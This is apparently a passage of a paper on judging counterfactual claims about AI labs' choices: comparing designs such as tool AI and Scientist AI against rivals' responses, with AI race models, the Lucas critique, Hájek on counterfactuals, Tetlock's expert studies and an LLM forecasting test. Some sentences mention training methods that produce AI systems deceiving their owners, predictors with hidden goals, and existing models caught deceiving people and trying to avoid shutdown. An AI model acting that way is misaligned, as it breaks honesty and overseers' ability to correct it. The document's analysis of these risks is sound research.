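Some hazards come from a system's design, regardless of who uses it. If a training method tends to produce systems that deceive their owners, a careful owner has the same problem as a careless one. That is a reason against the method, and recognising it requires no knowledge of the market. The argument works better for accidents than for misuse, which depends on who has the system. For example, Bengio's team concedes that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

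Supporters of the design view can also argue that engineering comparisons are more reliable than predictions about people. Engineers can run two systems on the same tasks a thousand times and have other engineers check the results, whereas nobody can rerun 2022 with one lab choosing differently. In the earlier model of a lab and its rival, reversing the rival's reaction changed the path comparison and left the design comparison the same. But a critic who leaves out the rival's response and still concludes that the world would have gone better is in effect predicting that the response would have made no difference, and that prediction is often poor.

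The design view does better when the claim is about a rule for the whole field. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. If a law like this binds every lab, the claim is about what would happen if all labs built differently. The most obvious objection to a careful design, that somebody else would have built the careless one, then applies only to developers the law doesn't reach.

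Bengio and colleagues take a similar position in their 2025 paper. They think only global coordination can end the race between labs and between countries, and they hope a safer way to get AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree. Their position supports asking legislators to favour the better design, but not the claim that one lab would have improved the world by adopting that design alone.

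Finally, anyone who wants to estimate responses needs to compare the designs first. Even someone who knew exactly how rivals would react to the checkable system would still need to know how well it works. The reaction also depends partly on the design, because customers leave if a system is slow and rivals copy it if it is cheap. How much speed, capability or revenue a developer gives up to make a system safer is therefore partly an engineering matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that Scientist AI involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If a finished system bears this out, rivals will gain less by offering a less safe one. But customers may want things besides accuracy. Fortune (2026) notes that a Scientist AI would not try to flatter or please anyone, and Drexler warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are "perversely appealing".

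The last of these four arguments is the hardest to dispute, but it shows only that comparing designs is necessary. For the view to hold, the comparison must also be sufficient.

### Better in every column

A defender of the design view might argue that we don't need to predict rivals' responses if the checkable system does better whatever they do. Decision theorists call this reasoning from dominance. In the following invented example, a is the system the lab built, b is the alternative, and higher numbers are better.

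| | Rivals are moderate | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Lab builds a | 70 | 30 |
| Lab builds b | 80 | 40 |

System b scores 10 higher than a in both columns. But suppose rivals stay moderate if the lab builds a but race if it builds b, perhaps because b takes longer to build and they see a chance to get ahead. Then the lab gets 70 by building a and 40 by building b. The design comparison is +10, the response term is 40 − 80 = −40, and the path comparison is −30.

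Dominance is a good reason to choose b only if the lab's choice doesn't affect which column it ends up in. A student who reasons that they will either pass or fail the exam, and that in both cases they would rather have spent the evening at the cinema, ignores the effect of studying on whether they pass. Models of AI races are meant to show when a lab's choice would affect its column. Ignoring that effect can also understate the case for b. If a provokes a race and b calms one, b is better by 50 points, not just the 10 a critic might cite.

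A stricter condition does allow a critic to reach the path claim without predicting what rivals would have done. It is that b's outcome under the worst feasible response is at least as good as a's actual outcome:

V(b, r) ≥ V(a, R(a)) for every response r that others could feasibly make to b.

If b passes the test, the world with b can't be worse than the real one, because the response b would have drawn, R(b), is one of the feasible ones. To show that it would have been better, the critic needs ">" in place of "≥". In the table, b's worst outcome is 40 and a's actual outcome is 70, so b fails. It would pass if it were robust enough to score 75 even in a race. Failing the test doesn't show that b would have been worse, because rivals might not have responded in the worst way open to them.

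Another way to pass is for the actual outcome to be bad already. If rivals were racing anyway when the lab built a, the actual outcome is 30, and b does better even in its worst case. A critic who thinks the race could hardly be more reckless can therefore argue almost entirely from the design. But that is a belief about rivals, and a stronger one than the belief that there is a race. The critic also has to know what rivals could have done, given their money, staff and computers, though this is usually easier to find out than what they would have done.

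Few designs will pass when the actual outcome is fairly good, because one company's safe system does nothing about another company's dangerous one. The guardrail version of Scientist AI comes closer to passing than most. Bengio's team proposed it partly in case people build powerful agents despite the risks, so it could still help after rivals had responded badly, if those rivals installed it.

### Would tools have stayed tools?

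In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on statistics and AI, objected that the distinction between tools and agents would not last in practice. Gwern gave two arguments, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that people want results more than advice. They use a map program to get somewhere, and would be happier if they didn't have to drive. A person who approves every step also slows the process down. If human checking takes half the time of each financial trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the speed of trading. In chess tournaments where players may consult programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more wins came from exploiting the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

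The other argument is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will get more out of its resources than one that takes whatever it is given. The Go program AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

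Gwern also questions Karnofsky's main example, Google Maps. Google presumably tests versions of it on users and keeps the ones that increase usage and revenue. Millions of drivers follow its directions, which changes the road traffic it measures. Together, the program, its users and the company's tests start to look like an agent with a hidden goal, although nobody instructed the program to execute anything. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route, in which someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The most powerful of these may be the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

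Only part of this argument is about how others would respond. The claim that customers and rivals would turn to agents is about R(b). But if tools learn less well than agents, the design itself is weaker, and b may bring fewer benefits in any environment. And if commercial use gradually turns tools into agents, a lab that chose b may not have b for long. Supporters of the design view can't dismiss these last two points as speculation about competitors.

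Karnofsky had already heard the objection that people would build agents to win a race for power. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theory of Friendly goals, because using it would slow them down, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This works against the institute, since reckless builders would defeat its proposal as well as his, but not when the alternative to a tool is the agent itself.

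Drexler's services could include agents for particular tasks. But he called the incentives to build agents that openly transform themselves "remarkably small", because a system of services could already provide whatever new abilities people wanted.

Bengio and colleagues' answer to the Google Maps problem is consequence invariance, a rule that forbids developers to choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. That is the kind of testing Gwern blames. A company could follow this rule, but it would have to keep following it while competitors used their customers' reactions to improve their products.

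By late 2026, the most capable commercial AI systems were ordinarily agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that labs make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. LawZero is also moving toward agents. Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he hoped eventually to design safe agents on the foundation of Scientist AI, and by July 2026 LawZero's research included agentic extensions. In LawZero's design, separate, auditable code takes the actions, and the predictor checks them.

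So Gwern was right about which way the market would push. If a leading lab had sold only tools, others would very likely have sold agents, and a path claim for tool AI has to allow for that. The spread of agents doesn't show that they are as safe as tools, or how quickly they would have arrived if a leading lab had spent its money on something else.

Drexler's record is mixed. Many agents now do a limited job for a client, much like the services he envisioned. But he also thought that AI could speed up basic AI research, with each improvement helping to produce the next, and that this could happen quickly without being a problem. Amodei now wants the law to limit the speed of a very similar process.

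This history also weakens the argument that responses are too hard to predict. Gwern correctly predicted the broad response about a decade ahead, mainly by asking what customers would pay for. It would have been much harder to predict when a particular rival would switch to agents or how much testing it would skip.

### Can anyone rank designs before building them?

A comparison is a priori if we can settle it by reasoning alone. Parts of these arguments are nearly a priori. A program with no instruction to act will not carry out its own plan, and the theorem about Scientist AI follows from its assumptions in a few lines. But neither point shows how much safer people would be. Leaving out the "execute" step gains little if drivers follow directions without looking at the road, and we can only find out whether they do by observing them.

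The theorem's assumptions are also partly empirical. Nobody can directly calculate R_shell or C_bad in practice. The paper suggests training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also assumes that a system trained mostly on people's claims will learn to answer questions about the facts behind them, and says that this needs testing. It specifies what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method.

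Even a direct comparison of designs depends on where the system will be used. The theorem measures danger against a system that withholds its answer, on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice. That assumption might not hold in an emergency ward, so a hospital and a research institute could reasonably rank the same two designs differently.

The proof could also be about the wrong thing. Karnofsky quotes a comment by Wei Dai, who points out that cryptographers have often proved a scheme secure and later found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of security. Karnofsky used this to argue against the plan to design a Friendly AI, but it also applies to formal arguments for safer designs. The 2026 paper is narrower in scope than that plan, since it covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents people build on it.

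Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that critics usually compare a system that exists with one that doesn't. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people and trying to avoid being shut down, and millions of users have found other faults. Nobody has had the chance to find the faults of a full-scale Scientist AI. Its supporters can allow for undiscovered faults, but they have to guess how many there are. Testing doesn't always end such disputes either. People still argue about whether the standard keyboard layout is worse than another, even though anyone can time typists on both.

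Supporters of the design view can accept all this and still decline to predict what rivals will do. They can build small versions of both systems, give them the same tasks and try to make both systems fail. The results would be stronger evidence than an argument based only on descriptions of the designs. But supporters would have to wait for those results before saying which design is safer, and a lab choosing between the two might have to decide sooner.

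## The case for tracing how others would have responded

Someone who compares only the designs and concludes that the world would have gone better is assuming, implausibly, that nobody else would have responded to the change. If the lab had released a slower system that outsiders could check, customers who wanted speed would have had to keep paying for the slower product. Investors would have had to see the sales figures and leave their money where it was. The rival would have had to launch on the same day at the same price, although it could have charged more.

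Supporters of tracing responses say that a claim about another path can't be about a world where only the design changes, because a lab that picks a design also gets others' reactions to it. On this view, comparing designs alone rarely settles which path is better, since few designs would be better even under the worst response.

### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar argument about government policy. In the 1970s many forecast a policy's effects with equations fitted to past data. Robert Lucas made the objection now known as the Lucas critique in a 1976 article. According to *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, policymakers who adopt a policy to exploit an estimated relationship can't rely on that relationship to persist. The past data reflect decisions people made under the old policy, and they may do better by deciding differently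 under the new one.

Lucas was building on work by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, and the classic example is inflation. Suppose prices rise by 2% in an average year, but by nothing in some years and by 4% in others, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Workers agree to wages that allow for 2%. When prices rise by 4%, employers find labour cheap compared with what they can charge, so they hire more people. In this invented economy, with everything in percent,

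unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation).

Unemployment is therefore 4% in the high-inflation years and 8% in the years without inflation. An economist who plots the figures finds that each extra point of inflation goes with one point less unemployment, and the government decides to aim for 4% inflation every year. This works until workers notice and ask for wages that allow for 4%, so the term in brackets returns to zero. Unemployment goes back to 6%, and prices now rise faster than before.

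People who forecast what a rival lab would have done can make the economist's mistake of assuming that past behavior would continue under a different strategy. Suppose a rival has always released its models about three months after the lab's. This doesn't show that the rival would have waited two more years if the lab had spent two more years on a checkable system. The rival may have followed three months behind only because the lab released something new every six months. Facing a two-year gap, it would probably have planned differently.

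This complicates the advice to hold a rival's dispositions fixed. A habit such as "release three months after the leader" is a disposition, but it may change if the leader acts very differently. The rival's goals and resources are more likely to stay the same. So are the equations in a causal model, but only if they describe those goals and resources rather than a habit that suited the old circumstances. Lucas's argument doesn't imply that every response is large, though, since few companies would rethink their strategy because a competitor took an extra two weeks.

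### When customers move

Another invented example shows how reactions can cancel the benefit of a better design. Two companies provide all the AI of some kind, and each serves half of all use. The lab's system causes 2 harmful incidents per million hours, and its rival's causes 4, so the average is 3. The lab could build a safer system that causes only 1. If it did so and kept a share s of all use, the average would be

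1 × s + 4 × (1 − s) = 4 − 3s.

| What happens | Lab's share | Rival's incidents per million hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab keeps its old design | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| The lab switches and nobody reacts | 1/2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| A third of the lab's customers go to the rival | 1/3 | 4 | 3 |
| Half of them go to the rival | 1/4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Half of them go, and the rival makes its system safer | 1/4 | 3 | 2.5 |

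When half the customers leave, total incidents rise, even though one company's system is much safer than before and the other's is no more dangerous. A quarter of all use has moved from a system with 2 incidents per million hours to one with 4, and this adds more incidents than the safer system prevents among the customers who stayed.

In the last row, half the lab's customers have left and the rival has changed its product, but these reactions cancel, so the response term is zero and the average is the same as in the row where nobody reacts. The rival would only need to get from 4 incidents down to about 3.67 for the switch to do no harm overall. A critic who counts the departing customers but not the rival's improvement can therefore be as wrong as one who counts neither.

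Another assumption behind the table is that people who leave the lab go to its rival. Suppose total use was 100 million hours, with 300 incidents, and half the lab's customers stopped using such systems. There would then be 225 incidents in 75 million hours. The average would still be 3 per million hours, but there would be a quarter fewer incidents, and those customers would lose whatever benefits the product gave them. Whether that counts as better depends on what the critic includes in V.

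### A race between teams

The market example takes everyone's reactions as given, whereas game theorists try to work them out from what each party wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind for AI, and several later models extend it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is large, capability matters more to winning than skimping on precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

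A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his coauthors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is short when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning instead of another team is worth s × e, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

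s = µ/(e × n), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The other two cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's, need more algebra. With µ = 1, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
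| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. More teams usually increase it, but not when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% for two such teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

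Teams are less safe when they know about their own or their rivals' capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know about each other or only about themselves depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

The model can also test the claim that AI would be safer if some lab had never existed. Take five teams with enmity 1 that know nobody's capability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Remove one team and suppose that the other four carry on as before. The winner's safety is still 0.2, so the risk is still 80%, and the missing lab seems to have made no difference. But with fewer competitors each team would choose 0.25, and the risk would fall to 75%. The whole benefit comes from the response. (It also depends on nobody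 founding a replacement, since the number of teams is fixed.)

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins, because research involves luck. They vary how much a small lead raises a competitor's chance of winning, and call a race more "decisive" when the lead matters more. When luck matters a lot, competitors gain little by cutting corners, so they are careful. Letting them see each other's capabilities is then safer than keeping those capabilities private, and it becomes more dangerous only in very decisive races. This matters for a system that outsiders can check, if the checks also show rivals how close they are.

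### When others spend the safety on speed

If the lab publishes the methods behind a safer design, every company can use them. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether this would always make everyone's systems safer. They worry about risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer.

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster for each unit of performance, and companies build systems with 10 units, for a risk of 20%. A breakthrough then cuts the chance per unit to 1%. If companies kept building systems with 10 units, the risk would fall to 10%. But they can now build systems with 20 units at the old risk of 20%, and each may feel it has to because the others will.

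Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the main exception. More performance eventually becomes prohibitively expensive, and companies that have reached that limit can't turn extra safety into speed. If the limit in the example were 12 units, the risk would stop at 12%. A modest safety improvement may therefore do the most good among reckless companies, because they are already at the limit, while careful ones can still speed up. The model can even produce cases where a safety improvement increases the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

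*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies both this effect and the effect of one lab's restraint. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The race starts with AI that can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. In the baseline, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

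| Change | Risk if nobody responds | Risk after labs respond |
|---|---|---|
| One lab cuts its capability research from 50% to 0.06% | 61% | 57% |
| Safety research yields 25% more knowledge at every lab | 63% | 66% |

When one lab almost stops, the others cut their own research to 35%, which adds to the benefit. When safety research becomes more productive, all three labs raise their capability research to 61%, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit. (The 61% risk in the table comes from Gan's formula for the industry's total hazard, assuming the other two labs keep their old speed.) Someone who ignored these responses would have underestimated the effect of the first change and overestimated that of the second, but would still have been right that both reduced risk.

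These figures come from an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would use 50% of their computing power for research. Each lab also picks one research share and keeps it for the whole race, so it can't speed up when a rival gets ahead.

Even the direction of rivals' response can depend on the value of the prize and the number of labs. Gan finds that when one of three labs slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a more hopeful result with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed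 and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work.

Sometimes a model doesn't predict a single response. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In pacing, the leader goes only so far past the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Two people could then agree about the danger, the profits and the speed of safety research, and still disagree about R(b), because it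 depends on what each firm expects of the other.

### What an account of responses has to contain

The models suggest that a critic needs to describe who could have responded, what they would have known, what they could have done, what they would have had to give up, and when they would have acted.

The list of responders should start with everyone who had both the means and a reason to act differently, which often includes more than the nearest rival. Race models usually fix the number of competitors, so they leave out new companies founded to fill a gap left by a lab. They also tend to leave out the lab's staff, who might take what they know elsewhere.

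People respond to what they believe, which may not be true. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the race. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A rival that sees a lab release nothing for a year might think the lab is being careful, is stuck, or is hiding something powerful, and could react differently in each case. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems for a while, because a firm that deviates can build a bigger lead before the other finds out.

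A rival's response also depends on its options and its position in the race. A rival that already uses every chip it can buy can't race much harder, and it can't copy a safety method that the lab keeps secret. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Trager and two colleagues, models races between states. In the model, a moderately hostile competitor that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, so a leader that slows down might let it catch up and use the technology.

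Whether anyone would take an option depends on what they would gain or lose compared with the alternatives. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a funder that makes computing power cheaper for one developer in order to make AI safer. A large enough subsidy makes AI safer because the developer can then both win and be careful. Subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors also usually helps. But if the developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes everyone less safe once all the developers have responded to it.

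Real people may not weigh costs the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the researchers expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk of a setback from doing so was 90% rather than 60%, but they found no significant difference. The links mentioned earlier, to the opponent's choices and to falling behind, came only from analyses the researchers ran after their original hypotheses had failed. A critic who knows what a rival stood to lose could still misjudge what it would have done.

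Two critics could agree on every event and still disagree about a path because they stopped counting on different dates. In the example of the two companies, suppose half the lab's customers leave three months after it switches designs, and the rival makes its system safer a year after that. The average is 2.5 incidents for the first three months, 3.25 for the next twelve, and 2.5 from then on. Over the first year, it is about 3.06, which is worse than the 3 there would have been without the switch. Over two years, it is about 2.88, which is better.

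A delay may also lead others to act earlier or later than they would have. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release a system too early to get the advantage of being first, or hold back to learn from a competitor's experiments. A delay by the lab could therefore delay a rival that had been waiting to learn from its release, but it would give an opening to a rival that had hoped to release first.

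### Does tracing just multiply guesses?

An obvious objection is that this is a lot to ask, and each item adds another chance to be wrong. Suppose an account has five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole account then has only about a 33% chance of being right. Someone who stops after comparing the designs has made fewer claims and may seem more likely to be right.

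Formal models don't remove the problem. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), another Uneasy Money post, complains that the models Lucas and his followers favoured had to be drastically simplified before they could produce any numbers. The race models above are simplified too. In the one by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its safety level only once, and there are no customers or regulators. In *Information in Risky Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own.

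The reply is that leaving out a response is also a guess, because it assumes the response is exactly zero. In the market example, that means assuming no customer minds the slower product, and anyone who forecast that would be asked for evidence.

A more careful critic might say that zero is the best estimate of the responses' effect when we don't know whether they would help or hurt. That can be reasonable, but it supports a weaker claim. Suppose the design is worth +10, and the responses are equally likely to be worth +20 or −20. On average the path is worth +10, the same as the design alone. But the actual result would be either +30 or −10, so there is only an even chance that the world would have gone better. The critic could recommend the safer design for its average value, but couldn't say with confidence that it would have made the world better.

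An account also doesn't have to be right at every step to be useful. In the market example, if the rival's product stays the same, the safer design helps whenever the lab keeps more than a third of all use. The critic therefore only has to show that the lab would have lost less than a third of its customers, not predict its exact share. Long contracts might be enough to show such a limited loss. When a design has a bigger advantage, the lab could lose more customers before the world was worse off, so the critic's estimate can be rougher.

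## How far such claims can be known

Even a rough estimate of how many customers a lab would have lost is about something that never happened. Some sceptics say there is often no fact about such things. Others accept that there may be one, but think people are so bad at finding it that their claims about other paths are worth little.

### Chance and the word "would"

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* begins with a coin that nobody ever tosses. If the result of a toss is a matter of chance, he says, then "if someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is false. The same sentence with "tails" is also false, because nothing about the world settles how the coin would have landed.

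Most people will accept that we can't say a fair coin would land heads if tossed, but they expect a heavily biased coin to be different. Suppose a coin has a 999,999 in a million chance of landing heads, and that this is high enough for us to say it would land heads. If we tossed it 100 million times, the same would be true of each toss, so the coin would land heads every time. But the chance of that is only about 3.7 × 10^−44, so by the same rule the coin would *not* land heads every time.

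We have to give up at least one assumption. One is that we can combine "it would land heads on the first toss" and "it would land heads on the second" into "it would land heads on both". Hájek accepts this step and instead rejects the assumption that a high chance is enough for "would". On his view, very few ordinary claims about what would have happened are true. If someone had let go of a cup, it might have met a gust of wind, or somebody might have caught it, so it is false that the cup would have hit the floor.

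Hájek has another argument, which works even if nothing happens by chance. Suppose a thin glass has one tough spot on its base. "If someone had struck the glass, it would have broken" is false, because it leaves open where the blow lands, and the blow might have landed on the tough spot. "If the lab had delayed its release" is unspecific in the same way. The lab might have announced the delay or kept it secret, and it might have delayed because it was worried about safety or because it was short of chips. If the rival would have rushed in some of these cases and waited in others, Hájek would say that "the rival would have rushed" and "the rival would have waited" are both false.

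One reply is that people ordinarily ignore remote possibilities, and that what they say is true once we allow for this. "All the beer is in the fridge" is true at a party even though there is beer elsewhere in the world. Hájek answers that counterfactuals feel different. A host who hears about the other beer can explain what they meant and stand by it. Someone who says a cup would have fallen, and then hears about the gust of wind, feels some pressure to take it back, because the wind was a possibility even when nobody was thinking about it.

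Other philosophers question the step from chance to falsehood. According to *Kocurek on chance and would*, a blog post on a 2022 paper, moving from "there would be a chance of tails" to "it could land tails" causes trouble when the antecedent includes more detail. For example, if the coin had been tossed and had landed heads, there would still have been a chance of tails when it left the hand, but it couldn't have landed tails. Stalnaker's later theory treats the sentence about the untossed coin as indeterminate rather than false, but that is no more useful to a critic who wants to assert it.

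### Claims about probability

Even Hájek leaves a good deal standing. He concedes that some claims about chances may well be true, such as the claim that Al Gore would have been more likely to win the 2000 presidential election with a harder campaign in Florida. In a later paper, Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, gives a definition for claims like this. "If A were the case, it is p probable that C would be the case" is true when

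chance of C given A = p,

with the chance taken at a time shortly before A, when A could still have gone either way. A plain "would" is the special case where p is 1. Many ordinary counterfactuals then come out false but approximately true, much as "France is hexagonal" is close enough for most purposes.

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, uses the same quantity but sets a lower threshold. He counts a counterfactual as true when the chance of the consequent given the antecedent is very high, so a few exceptions don't matter. "If the match were struck, it would light" can be true although a struck match occasionally fails. This disagreement about the word "would" matters little for arguments about AI labs, because on both accounts we need to know the chance.

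The puzzle about the coin does have a practical use, though. Suppose a lab withdraws from a market, and each of 20 other companies has a 90% chance of not filling the gap. A critic could reasonably say of each company that it probably wouldn't have stepped in. But if their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 stay out is only about 12%, so at least one would probably fill the gap, even though nobody can say which.

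A path claim can also be about averages. Go back to the invented numbers in which the actual outcome is worth 50. The checkable system is worth 60 if rivals carry on as before and 42 if they cut their own testing. If the chance that they cut it is q, the alternative is worth, on average,

60 × (1 − q) + 42 × q = 60 − 18q.

This is better than 50 as long as q is below about 56%. The critic only has to say that rivals were at least about as likely as not to leave their testing alone, and doesn't have to say what they would have done.

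Hájek lists several ways even these claims can fail. The stated chance may be wrong, or the antecedent may be too vague to fix one. For example, "if the coin had been tossed" doesn't rule out a feeble toss an inch above a table, which wouldn't have the usual chance of heads. He also suggests that some events, including free choices, may have no chance at all. If free choices have none, "there was a 30% chance that the rival's chief executive would have launched early" isn't true as a claim about objective chance. We can still read the 30% as how confident the evidence should make us, which is probably what most people who give such numbers mean.

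Leitgeb acknowledges that scientific theories don't normally supply the chance that one thing would have happened given some remote event in the past, or even the chance that a student would come to a lecture after meeting a particular person on the way. Nor does any theory supply the chance that a rival's board would have approved an early launch. Someone who knows the industry has to estimate that chance, so it matters how good such estimates are.

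### How experts judge near misses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years studying how experts on world politics think about close-call counterfactuals, his term for claims that history nearly went another way. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), he measured which theories such experts favoured, how much they liked simple and settled explanations, and how plausible they found various close calls.

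The experts tended to reject a close call when it threatened their own account of the past. Someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the Cold War peaceful, for instance, has a reason to deny that the two sides nearly fought a nuclear war. In a second study in Tetlock's article, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept close calls, because they could then say that what they predicted had almost happened. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple, settled explanations.

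Evidence didn't easily correct this. In three of the dozen studies reported in *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), Tetlock varied what a hypothetical archival discovery showed about a disputed counterfactual. Experts found ways to discount discoveries that went against their side. Some of their objections may have been fair, since archives can mislead, but they looked for objections mainly when they disliked the result.

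Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found an error in the other direction, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked experts how likely a peaceful end and a more violent end to the Cuban missile crisis had been at successive points in October 1962. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, and they came to only slightly more. Experts also judged six specific kinds of violent ending separately, and those six probabilities plus the probability of peace came to well above 100%. Spelling out the ways things could have gone wrong made each one easier to imagine, so the experts assigned too much probability in total. Experts who were open to complicated explanations, and so less inclined to reject close calls, were more prone to this error.

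Both errors could affect arguments about AI. A founder who joined the race because it seemed unstoppable has a reason to deny that the race nearly didn't start, while a critic who resigned from the same lab has a reason to think one more vote would have changed everything. A long, vivid account of how rivals would have responded, which the case for tracing responses seems to require, may persuade people partly because of its length and vividness. One precaution is to estimate the probability of the whole group of outcomes first, then of each part, and check that the parts add up to the whole.

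Tetlock's results don't show that the experts were wrong about any particular near miss. Nobody knows how close the missile crisis came to war, and if deterrence did make war unlikely, an expert who says so is right to deny that it was close. The experts' probabilities for the missile crisis are stronger evidence of a mistake, because probabilities that add up to more than 100% can't all be right, however close the crisis came to war.

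### Language models on policy counterfactuals

Predictions about what would have happened can be tested on cases where researchers have established the answer. Yanjie He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, collected 40 policies whose effects economists and other social scientists had estimated with credible methods, such as randomized trials or comparisons with places that lacked the policy. The study used these cases to test four language models: GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. For 26 of the policies, the models had to predict whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. For the other 14, they answered a yes-or-no question. The study ran each model on each case ten times with each of five prompt styles, for 8,000 trials in total.

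The models were right 79.6% of the time overall. That figure overstates their ability, because they scored 98.7% on the 14 yes-or-no questions, all of which had the correct answer "no". They scored 69.3% on the questions about direction, where guessing would give about 33%.

He had sorted the cases by whether the real finding matched what an informed layperson would expect. One counterintuitive finding is that parents collected their children late from daycare *more* often after the centres introduced fines for lateness. On the questions about direction, the results were:

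| | Correct overall | Gain from asking the model to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive cases | 68.2% | 26.7 percentage points |
| Counterintuitive cases | 69% | 13.8 percentage points |

Having the models list causes and confounding factors before answering helped to a different degree in counterintuitive cases than in others, though the models were not worse at counterintuitive cases overall. He's explanation is that the reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and remains partly influenced by it. Some individual cases fit this well. For example, the models were right about the daycare fines only 39% of the time, although the original study is famous.

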